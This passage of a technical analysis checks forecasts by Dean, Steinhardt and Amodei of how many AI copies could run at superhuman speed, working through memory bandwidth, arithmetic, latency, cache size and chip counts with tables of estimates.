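In the later quarters, the number of chips rises to 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000, and the model shrinks to 5 trillion parameters in the third quarter and 2 trillion in the fourth. If the cache per copy stays at 25 gigabytes, the formula reproduces all three rows with about six chips per instance. The table therefore seems to use this formula or a very similar one.

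These inputs do not allow the million copies given in the summary. At 665 tokens a second, 10,000 chips can read the caches of at most 433,000 copies, even if reading the weights takes no time. But a model with a fifth of the parameters would normally have fewer and narrower layers, and so a smaller cache. If depth grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as is usual, the cache falls to about 9 gigabytes. With six chips per instance, the total is then almost exactly a million copies. The summary's figure may come from this calculation, but the match could be a coincidence.

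### What the formula allows

The table gives the number of copies that the 4,000 chips of early 2027 could run at 30 and 50 times human speed. Its last column shows a separate limit set by arithmetic.

| Speed multiple and baseline | Tokens per second | Copies with 4 chips per instance | Copies with 10 chips per instance | Most copies at peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times, Steinhardt | 250 | 261,000 | 381,000 | 320,000 |
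| 30 times, Dean | 400 | 88,000 | 208,000 | 200,000 |
| 50 times, Steinhardt | 420 | 74,000 | 194,000 | 190,000 |
| 50 times, Dean | 665 | none | 93,000 | 120,000 |

If memory bandwidth is the only limit, the scenario's 200,000 copies can run at 400 tokens a second with ten chips per instance. With four, the company would have to accept Steinhardt's baseline. In September, it would have 8,000 chips and a model half the size. At 665 tokens a second, the formula then gives 146,000 copies with four chips per instance and 266,000 with ten. At 420 tokens a second, it gives 349,000 and 469,000. The claim of 300,000 is near the middle of that range, so the scenario follows reasonably well from Dean's inputs, though it is harder to judge whether those inputs are realistic.

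### Arithmetic

Dean's calculation counts only the time spent reading memory. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters also needs 20 trillion operations for every token. At the first-quarter point, 69 million tokens a second require 1.38 × 10²¹ operations a second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. If each halving of precision doubles that rate, the 4,000 chips can do 1.6 × 10²¹ at 4 bits. The first-quarter point uses about 86% of peak arithmetic, and the slow extreme of 440,000 copies on 1,000 chips uses 99%.

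These percentages leave little room for inefficiency. Attention over the 20,000 tokens before each new one adds about 5% to the arithmetic, which brings the first-quarter point to 91% of the peak. Epoch AI's serving estimates assume real systems reach 65% of the peak. At that efficiency, the chips could generate about 52 million tokens a second, enough for 208,000 copies at 250 tokens a second or 130,000 at 400. The scenario's March claim of 200,000 copies at 400 tokens a second needs 80 million, exactly the theoretical peak.

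Reading prompts takes about as much arithmetic per token as writing. Dean's supplement assumes one input token for each output token when estimating OpenAI's 2024 traffic. With that mix, the first-quarter copies would need more than 170% of the peak. An automated researcher might process less input than that, because the system can reuse the cache for text it has already processed, but every test result and message from another copy is new input.

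Dean measures size in "dense-equivalent" parameters. The supplement counts a mixture-of-experts model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them used per token, as a 10-trillion-parameter model. Compared with a dense model of that size, its weights need a quarter of the arithmetic, but in a large batch the chips have to read 10 terabytes of weights per pass instead of 5. At 230 tokens a second, the company could then run only about 100,000 copies with four chips per instance, or about 340,000 with ten. The conversion therefore works only if the company can spread each instance widely.

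### Time per layer

At 230 tokens a second, a pass through 250 layers has to finish in 4.3 milliseconds, or about 17 microseconds per layer. The limit falls to 10 microseconds per layer at 400 tokens a second and to 3 at the fast extreme of 1,350. Erdil's figures for H100s imply delays alone of about 43 microseconds per layer. With those delays, a model this deep could not exceed 93 tokens a second even if reading its memory took no time.

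Erdil's figures describe older systems, and a chip built for fast serving would surely do better. The fastest exchanges between chips described earlier took about 2.4 microseconds among eight H200s. Two of those per layer add 1.2 milliseconds to each pass. If the chips can't read memory during the exchanges, the number of copies at 230 tokens a second falls from 301,000 to 163,000 with four chips per instance. Four chips per instance can no longer reach 400 tokens a second, and ten chips per instance can run 70,000 copies at that speed instead of 208,000. No arrangement with ten chips or fewer per instance reaches 665 tokens a second.

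Ordinary serving software would be far too slow for the scenario. Epoch AI made good predictions for DeepSeek-R1, which has 61 layers, by assuming a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. If the delay grows with the number of layers, it would be about 20 milliseconds for the scenario's model, which would limit it to fewer than 50 passes a second. The scenario therefore needs either software that runs the whole pass as one program or a shallower and wider model.

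### Splitting at no cost

In the formula, adding chips to an instance always helps. At 400 tokens a second, the 4,000 chips can run 21,000 copies with three chips per instance, 88,000 with four, 208,000 with ten and 248,000 with twenty. The number keeps rising because each instance's weights serve more copies of the model, and the formula includes no delay that would make an extra chip counterproductive.

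The supplement explicitly assumes that the connections between chips are good enough, and Dean is "relatively confident" that communication would not change the curves significantly. That is reasonable for the volume of data. With about 300 copies in a batch and one byte per value, each of four chips would send roughly 11 gigabytes per pass to the others. Spread evenly over the pass, that is 2.6 terabytes a second, a tiny fraction of what the chip reads from its own memory. The delay before each piece of data arrives is more of a problem.

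The splitting is also more extensive than the word "chip" suggests, because each chip has the area of 60 H100s. Dean estimates that a silicon wafer yields about 28 working H100-sized chips, so each of these larger chips would take more than two wafers' worth. Four of them would have as much silicon as 240 H100s, and ten as much as 600. The largest groups of chips with fast links that Nvidia sells today, in the GB200 and GB300 racks, contain 72. Communication might be much faster inside one giant chip than between separate chips, but data would still have to cross the giant chip hundreds of times per token.

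### Caches and longer texts

The assumed cache is 1.25 megabytes per token, about 18 times as much as in DeepSeek-V3, mostly because the model is larger. In each layer, Dean's model stores 10,000 values per token, or a fifth of its width, while DeepSeek-V3 stores 576, or about 8% of its width. A model with Dean's dimensions and DeepSeek's compression would need 10 gigabytes per copy instead of 25. The assumed cache size is therefore cautious, at least if the compression works as well in a much larger model.

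Storing the cache at 4 bits is a more aggressive assumption. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights but an 8-bit cache for Kimi K2.6. An 8-bit cache would double the 25 gigabytes and, unless arithmetic was already the limit, halve the number of copies at any given speed and number of chips per instance. Better compression would hardly help the first-quarter point, because arithmetic limits the dense model to at most 348,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, however small their caches are.

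The length of the texts matters more. Dean calls 20,000 tokens typical of use through OpenAI's API in early 2025, while the median for coding agents in AgentX is 140,000. At that length, one copy's cache is 175 gigabytes and the formula gives a seventh as many copies. The 300,000 copies of early 2027 fall to 43,000, and the 208,000 copies at 400 tokens a second fall to 30,000.

Agents doing research would probably need long texts, since they have to keep track of code, results and earlier attempts. Working from summaries or using sparse attention could reduce that burden. In the scenario, Agent-3 has a memory made of vectors instead of text, which might serve the same purpose. But a company can't count on all of these savings and also assume the model behaves like an ordinary transformer with a 20,000-token text.

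The assumed chip would at least have plenty of memory for agents that are waiting. SemiAnalysis describes how long conversations fill the fast memory of current systems, so that the software has to move caches to slower memory or to disks. At 230 tokens a second, an instance on four of Dean's chips has over 50 terabytes to spare, because it doesn't have time to read more than a fraction of what it can hold. With texts of 140,000 tokens, it could keep about seven paused agents ready for each one that was writing. (The supplement's footnote on the memory would halve the capacity. It describes 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which come to 8.6 terabytes per chip rather than 17.8. At high speeds this affects only the paused agents, since the chip reads about 3 terabytes per pass.)

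### Why speed looks so cheap

A company with 4,000 of these chips could run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens a second with one chip per instance. If it moved to ten chips per instance and ran each copy ten times as fast, at 450 tokens a second, the formula would give 176,000 copies, exactly a tenth as many, so total output would stay the same. On the measured curve for current Nvidia hardware, a similar increase in speed, from 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut the number of copies per chip by a factor of about 300.

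This doesn't mean Dean's forecast is wrong by a factor of thirty, because the number of copies lost to a speedup depends on how close the system is to its maximum speed. With ten chips per instance, the formula allows a maximum of 1,440 tokens a second, and 450 is less than a third of that. With four chips, the maximum is 576, and going from 56 to 560 tokens a second would cut the number of copies from 1.86 million to fewer than 6,000, a factor of about 325. The formula produces the same steep loss as the benchmark, but only near a maximum that Dean's assumptions place much higher.

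The models also differ in how much they gain from large batches. In the supplement's first-quarter setting, caches, which copies cannot share, make up 60% of the memory read in each pass, so a small batch loses little throughput. DeepSeek-R1 has a very compact cache, so it gains a lot of throughput from large batches and loses that gain when the company uses smaller ones for speed. The benchmark also includes the work of reading prompts and all the delays of real software.

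The measured curve therefore shows how current systems behave, but not how the 2027 chip would. Delays could still make the chip behave more like current systems. If exchanges between chips add 1.2 milliseconds to every pass, the maximum speed for ten chips per instance falls from 1,440 to about 530 tokens a second, and 400 would be near the top of the range instead of moderate.

### What could raise the number

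Dean leaves out speculative decoding. If the model drafts one token at a time and accepts 80% of the drafts, each pass yields an average of 1.8 tokens, so a copy running at 400 tokens a second needs about 222 passes a second. But a dense model leaves these chips with little spare arithmetic capacity, so longer drafts would soon reduce the number of copies they can run.

Models may also need fewer parameters than expected. Dean multiplies an estimated 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, which gives 6.3 trillion, but the supplement uses 10 trillion. It forecasts that by the end of the year a far more capable model will need only 2 trillion, because automated research makes the algorithms more efficient. If the company had that model in March, its 4,000 chips could run 248,000 copies at 400 tokens a second with four chips per instance, before accounting for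 any delays. But this argument can't support the March claim within the scenario, because there the efficiency gains come from the copies whose number is in question.

The next table applies these considerations to the 4,000 chips. The calculations use ten chips per instance, 1.2 milliseconds of exchanges per pass, 65% of peak arithmetic and 78% of the rated bandwidth. Spector and colleagues' single-program software reached that share of bandwidth on an H100. The mixture-of-experts rows use Dean's example with 20 trillion parameters. All rows leave out the work of reading prompts and running a drafter, and all drafts have an 80% acceptance rate.

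| Model | Tokens of context | Drafted tokens per pass | Copies at 250 tokens a second | Copies at 400 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20,000 | 0 | 172,000 | 37,000 |
| Dense | 20,000 | 1 | 178,000 | 111,000 |
| Dense | 140,000 | 1 | 66,000 | 31,000 |
| Mixture of experts | 20,000 | 4 | 466,000 | 291,000 |
| Mixture of experts | 140,000 | 4 | 134,000 | 70,000 |

A mixture-of-experts model could run the claimed 200,000 copies with short texts, even at the higher speed. With long texts, it could run about a third as many at 400 tokens a second. Only the dense model without speculative decoding, or with very long texts, falls short by a factor of five or more. The bottom two rows seem the most relevant, because the best large open models already use a mixture of experts and speculative decoding is routine. Based on those rows, the March claim seems somewhat optimistic for today's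 coding agents.

The company could also give the copies more chips. The 6% share comes from a part of the supplement that Dean labels a best guess, not an informed forecast. Dean doesn't set the share higher because the company would then have more research labour than it could use and too little compute for experiments. In the first quarter, the company uses 30% of its compute for training and 27% for generating synthetic data. If the hardware delivered only a third of the expected copies, the company could triple the share to 18% and still have most of its compute left. A tenfold shortfall would be much harder to make up, because it would take 60% of the company's compute.

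### The chip that Dean assumed and the racks of 2026

The hypothetical chip is best compared with a whole rack. Epoch AI lists the specifications of Nvidia's two current systems with 72 linked chips.

| | Dean's 2027 chip | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 720 | 576 | 576 |
| Memory, terabytes | 17.8 | 13.4 | 20.7 |
| 4-bit operations, 10¹⁵ a second | about 400 | 720 | 1,080 |

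Either rack has four fifths of the bandwidth assumed for each chip and considerably more arithmetic throughput, so 5,000 racks would match the total bandwidth of the 4,000 chips. That is about a tenth of the 48,000 racks that Epoch AI counts as sold so far. Enough hardware therefore already exists, though no company would necessarily devote that much of it to running its own AI researchers.

Using GB200 racks would take up a larger share of the company's compute, however. Dean's chip has 2.25 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as a GB200 rack. By Dean's measure, 5,000 racks amount to 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of what the company has in early 2027 instead of 6%. If the company kept to 400,000 H100-equivalents, it could run only about 2,200 racks. At four racks per instance, these would support about 111,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, compared with 301,000 on the special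 chips. Both figures are for ideal reading times and 20,000 tokens of context.

The March claim also has a timing problem. The supplement measures the first-quarter budget in 2027 chips, but Dean expects companies to automate chip design and increase their own production during that year, so a company could hardly have thousands of 2027 chips running by March. It would more likely use Nvidia chips, whose bandwidth is also rising. Dean projected 19.2 terabytes a second for a Rubin-generation chip, and 72 of those together would have nearly twice the bandwidth of the in-house chip.

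Progress in serving so far gives the forecast some support. In a November 2026 data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The capacity to run agents therefore grew nearly twice as much as the added computing capacity alone would explain. In Dean's table, total output grows 3.7 times between the first and last quarters of 2027. At the rate Li measured, it would grow about 3.1 times over those nine months.

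### If the dates slip

The scenario's writers now expect its main events later than 2027. In a note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025, they made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, compares its forecasts for 2025 with what happened. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and human labour, the writers put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

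Their estimates have since become earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly further. In the project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

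A delay makes the claim about copies easier to meet. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year. If it did, and the model stayed the same size, the same 6% share would run more than three times as many copies a year later. That is about enough to close the shortfall for a mixture-of-experts model with long texts at 400 tokens a second. Slower growth in compute or a larger model would reduce that gain.

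## Checking earlier forecasts by Steinhardt and Amodei

Two well-known statements made before *AI 2027* also combined large numbers of copies with superhuman speed, but gave much less detail about the hardware. In 2023, Steinhardt forecast that the organisation behind a leading model in 2030 could run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, or fewer copies at 125 times. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a future AI that runs as millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed.

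### From a training run to 1.8 million copies

Steinhardt notes that an organisation still has its chips after training a model, so he asks how much the model could write with the same amount of arithmetic as its training took. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations. One forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same arithmetic is enough for about 900 billion passes, each producing one token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 500 tokens a minute, or 263 million in a year without sleep. The 900 billion tokens therefore equal about 3,400 years of human thought.

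The size of the model cancels out of this ratio. Training on one token costs about as much as three forward passes, so the arithmetic of a training run is enough to write three tokens for every token of training text. Forecasting the number of copies then comes down to forecasting the amount of text:

1. Steinhardt expects a training run in 2030 to take 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's.
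2. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text, the text grows with the square root of the budget. That is a factor of about 180, which raises 3,400 years to 620,000.
3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its budget. A smaller model trained on more text would have had four times the ratio, which brings the total to 2.5 million years.
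4. Good text may run out, although models can generate more of it. Steinhardt therefore lowers the factor of 180 to about 100 and arrives at 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

The factors in the last step multiply to 1.4 million rather than 1.8 million, a small difference compared with that range. A "year" here means 8,760 hours of thinking, so 1.8 million years would be nearly 8 million working years of 2,000 hours each.

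Steinhardt gives no model size, but the other figures imply one. 1.8 million years of human thinking is 4.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens, so 10²⁸ operations come to 2.1 × 10¹³ per token. A dense model that uses that many operations per token has between 10 and 11 trillion parameters. That is close to the 10 trillion Dean assumes for the first quarter of 2027, but about five times the 2 trillion Dean assumes for the last quarter.

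### Correcting the conversion to 125 times human speed

At 5 times human speed, a copy writes about 42 tokens a second. Under Steinhardt's square law, making each copy k² times as fast divides total throughput by k and the number of copies by k³. With k = 5, each copy runs 25 times as fast, at about 1,040 tokens a second, and total throughput falls to a fifth.

The 1.8 million slow copies think as much as 9 million people. At 125 times human speed, 14,400 copies do a fifth of that, or as much thinking as 1.8 million people. In 3 days, those copies do about 15,000 years of work.

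An early version of the post instead had 360,000 copies, each doing a year's work in 3 days. Steinhardt had divided the number of copies by five, but he should have divided the throughput by five. On his figures, the fast copies would do five times as much thinking as the slow ones on the same chips. The post describes the speedup as "paying 5x more per FLOP", but an organisation with five times as many chips could still run only 72,000 copies at the higher speed. It would need 25 times as many chips to run 360,000.

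The same post states the rule correctly, and only the example was wrong. A commenter reported that Tom Davidson, who had published a similar forecast, had noticed the error, and Steinhardt replied that he had fixed it. At least one reposted copy still has the old figure of 360,000, so it may well keep appearing in discussions of the forecast.

The DeepSeek-R1 runs that asb collected can be used to test the rule itself. The table compares the predicted and measured loss of copies, starting from copies that run at 23 tokens a second.

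| Tokens a second per copy | Speedup | Copies fall by a factor of, by the rule | Copies fall by a factor of, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 98 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 129 | 5.6 | 13 | 27 |
| 178 | 7.7 | 22 | 78 |
| 250 | 10.9 | 36 | 314 |

Steinhardt derived the rule from a single matrix multiplication, yet it is remarkably accurate up to about 100 tokens a second, or 12 times human speed. Above that speed it predicts too many copies, by a factor of nine at 250 tokens a second. The fastest run reached 279 tokens a second, far below the 1,040 that his forecast requires.

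A dense model of the implied size probably could not reach that speed on current chips. Davies and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 780 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B on 128 linked chips. If maximum speed falls with the square root of model size, the limit for a model 26 times as large is about 150 tokens a second. Speculative decoding might triple that to 450, or a little over 50 times human speed. A mixture-of-experts model could be faster.

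Steinhardt also warned that newer chips might leave less room for such speedups, because their arithmetic had improved faster than their memory. He measured how fast a chip can go while its arithmetic units stay busy by dividing the cube of its memory bandwidth by the square of its arithmetic speed. This measure fell from 87 million for the A100 to 7.2 million for the H100. But the arithmetic speed he used for the H100 was about twice its 16-bit rate without sparsity, and correcting that raises its score to about 30 million. The B200 scores about 100 million, so the decline he worried about has since reversed.

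### How many more chips the slow copies need

The 1.8 million years are an amount of work, and the number of copies that can do it at once depends on how quickly the chips can process it. Copies running at 5 times human speed would finish in 2.4 months. In that time, the chips would have to do as much arithmetic as in the whole training run. The training fleet could do this only if training had taken 2.4 months or less.

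Steinhardt allowed for a training run of up to 1.2 years. He calculated that after a run of that length, the training fleet could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. At 5 times human speed, it could run only 300,000. To run all 1.8 million at the faster speed, the organisation would need 6 times its training fleet after a 1.2-year run, 2.5 times after a six-month run, and 1.25 times after a three-month run.

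The copies need 1.6 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ a day. That is roughly 14 times the 10²⁵ operations a day that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. By that measure, the copies need about 800,000 H100-equivalents at full speed, or 1.2 million at the 65% efficiency assumed for real systems. These figures exclude the work of reading prompts, which in the benchmarks takes more arithmetic than writing the replies.

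Steinhardt thought that an organisation with strong reasons could run ten times as many copies by adding chips, since training GPT-4 had used only about 0.01% of the world's computing resources. The organisation could rent the extra chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI likewise finds that the top labs leave a lot of AI compute to others, but expects that the labs' share may grow much larger within a few years. If so, there would be less spare capacity to rent in 2030 than there is now.

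Some models already run at about the speed Steinhardt forecast for 2030. His median was 5 times human speed, and the standard versions of OpenAI's recent flagship models run at about 4.5 to 6.5 times by his baseline. The forecast number of copies is also feasible for models of today's size. Interpolating between the DeepSeek-R1 runs gives about 31 copies per GB200 chip at 42 tokens a second, so 1.8 million copies would take about 57,000 chips, less than 2% of the world's GB200s and GB300s. But the model the forecast implies would need nearly 300 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-R1.

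### What Amodei's range means

Amodei gives both numbers in one sentence, in a list of properties that define "powerful AI". The resources used for training "can be repurposed to run millions of instances", and the model can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed". Amodei adds that the number of instances matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. The next item in the list describes "each of these million copies" working separately or together. The natural reading is that the copies all run at this speed at the same time, though Amodei doesn't say that the whole million would reach 100x.

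Amodei's claim is much more modest than it sounds, because he writes in a footnote that 10 to 100 times human speed is roughly the current speed of AI systems, which can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If a page has 500 words, writing it in 20 seconds takes 33 tokens a second. That is 10 times as fast as a person dictating at 150 words a minute and 100 times as fast as one composing at 15, so the same speed can count as either end of the range. By Steinhardt's baseline for thinking, it is only 4 times human speed.

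The table shows what a million copies would require under each reading. Several million would need proportionally more. The chip counts are again interpolated between the DeepSeek-R1 runs, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Reading of the speed | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page in 20 seconds | 33 | 33 million | 24,000 |
| 10 times human thinking | 84 | 84 million | 90,000 |
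| 30 times human thinking | 250 | 250 million | 4.7 million |
| 100 times human thinking | 840 | 840 million | no measured run is this fast |

Both numbers can therefore be true at once at the writing speed in the footnote, and at 10 times the speed of thought. At 30 times the speed of thought, a million copies would need more than the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that exist, though better software or specialised chips could lower that count considerably. A single copy can come close to the top of the range even when compared with thinking speed, since OpenAI's Ultrafast tier has run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or about 90 times the speed of human thought. But no one has publicly measured anything near a million copies running at that rate.

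Longer prompts could change the result even for the easy cases. By Epoch AI's estimates, lengthening prompts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of the same chips to one-fortieth, so running a million copies at 33 tokens a second each would take nearly a million chips instead of 24,000.

Google's traffic indicates how much text a large company's chips already handle. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's API, through which other firms use its models, had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, or about 530 million a second. Such totals usually include the tokens that models read. If a ninth were output, as in the benchmark requests, Google's models would be writing 59 million tokens a second, equivalent to 1.8 million copies at Amodei's 33 tokens a second each. If they read about 25 tokens for each one written,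 as coding agents do with their longer prompts, the equivalent would be about 600,000 copies. Much of this traffic presumably goes to small, cheap models, so it doesn't show that Google could run as many copies of its best model.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is harder to turn into a hardware requirement. It repeats the definition almost word for word and then asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. Amodei writes that AI systems can run "hundreds of times faster than humans", yet this country takes only ten cognitive actions for each human one. The lower figure may allow for time spent waiting on people and slow software, but the essay doesn't explain the difference there. At 10 times human thinking speed, 50 million copies would write 4.2 billion tokens a second. At 200 times, they would write 84 billion, about four times what Epoch AI estimates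 all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with short prompts. The 50 million is an illustration rather than a forecast.

### The form of a complete claim

A claim about copies can be checked only if it gives the size of the model, the length of the texts, the chips, the speed per copy in tokens per second, and the number of copies generating text at that speed at once. For a mixture-of-experts model, the size should include total and active parameters and the numerical precision. The chips should include those that process prompts.

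| Claim | Model | Context, tokens | Chips | Tokens a second per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2030 | about 10 trillion parameters, implied | not given | 1 to 6 training fleets | 42 | 1.8 million |
| Steinhardt, 2030, fast | the same | not given | the same | 1,040 | 14,400 |
| Amodei | not given | not given | the training cluster | 33 to 840, depending on the baseline | "millions" |
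| Dean, end of 2027 | 2 trillion parameters | 20,000 | 10,000 special inference chips | 665 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, measured | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active, 4-bit | about 8,000 | 64 GB200 | 98 | about 480 |

Of the forecasters, Dean comes closest to giving all the figures needed to check a forecast. One sentence in the supplement's summary gives the number of copies, their speed as a multiple and in words per second, the share of the company's compute and the type of chip. The supplement gives the model size and context length elsewhere, so a reader can rebuild the calculation and find where it might be wrong.

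Units such as "digital workers" also need a definition. If one worker is the computation of one human brain, assumed to be 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day amount to about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own method put the number in the millions.

A reported speed also needs a date, because providers change a model's speed as demand and software change. Fabien Roger recorded about 3,000 tokens a minute for one version of GPT-4 shortly after its release and about 1,200 later, a drop from 6 times human thinking speed to 2.4 times.

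Amodei's claim would need only a few additions to fit the form. It would then describe a million copies of a model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active), stored at 4 bits and running on about 24,000 GB200 chips, with each copy writing 33 tokens a second after a prompt of 8,000 tokens.
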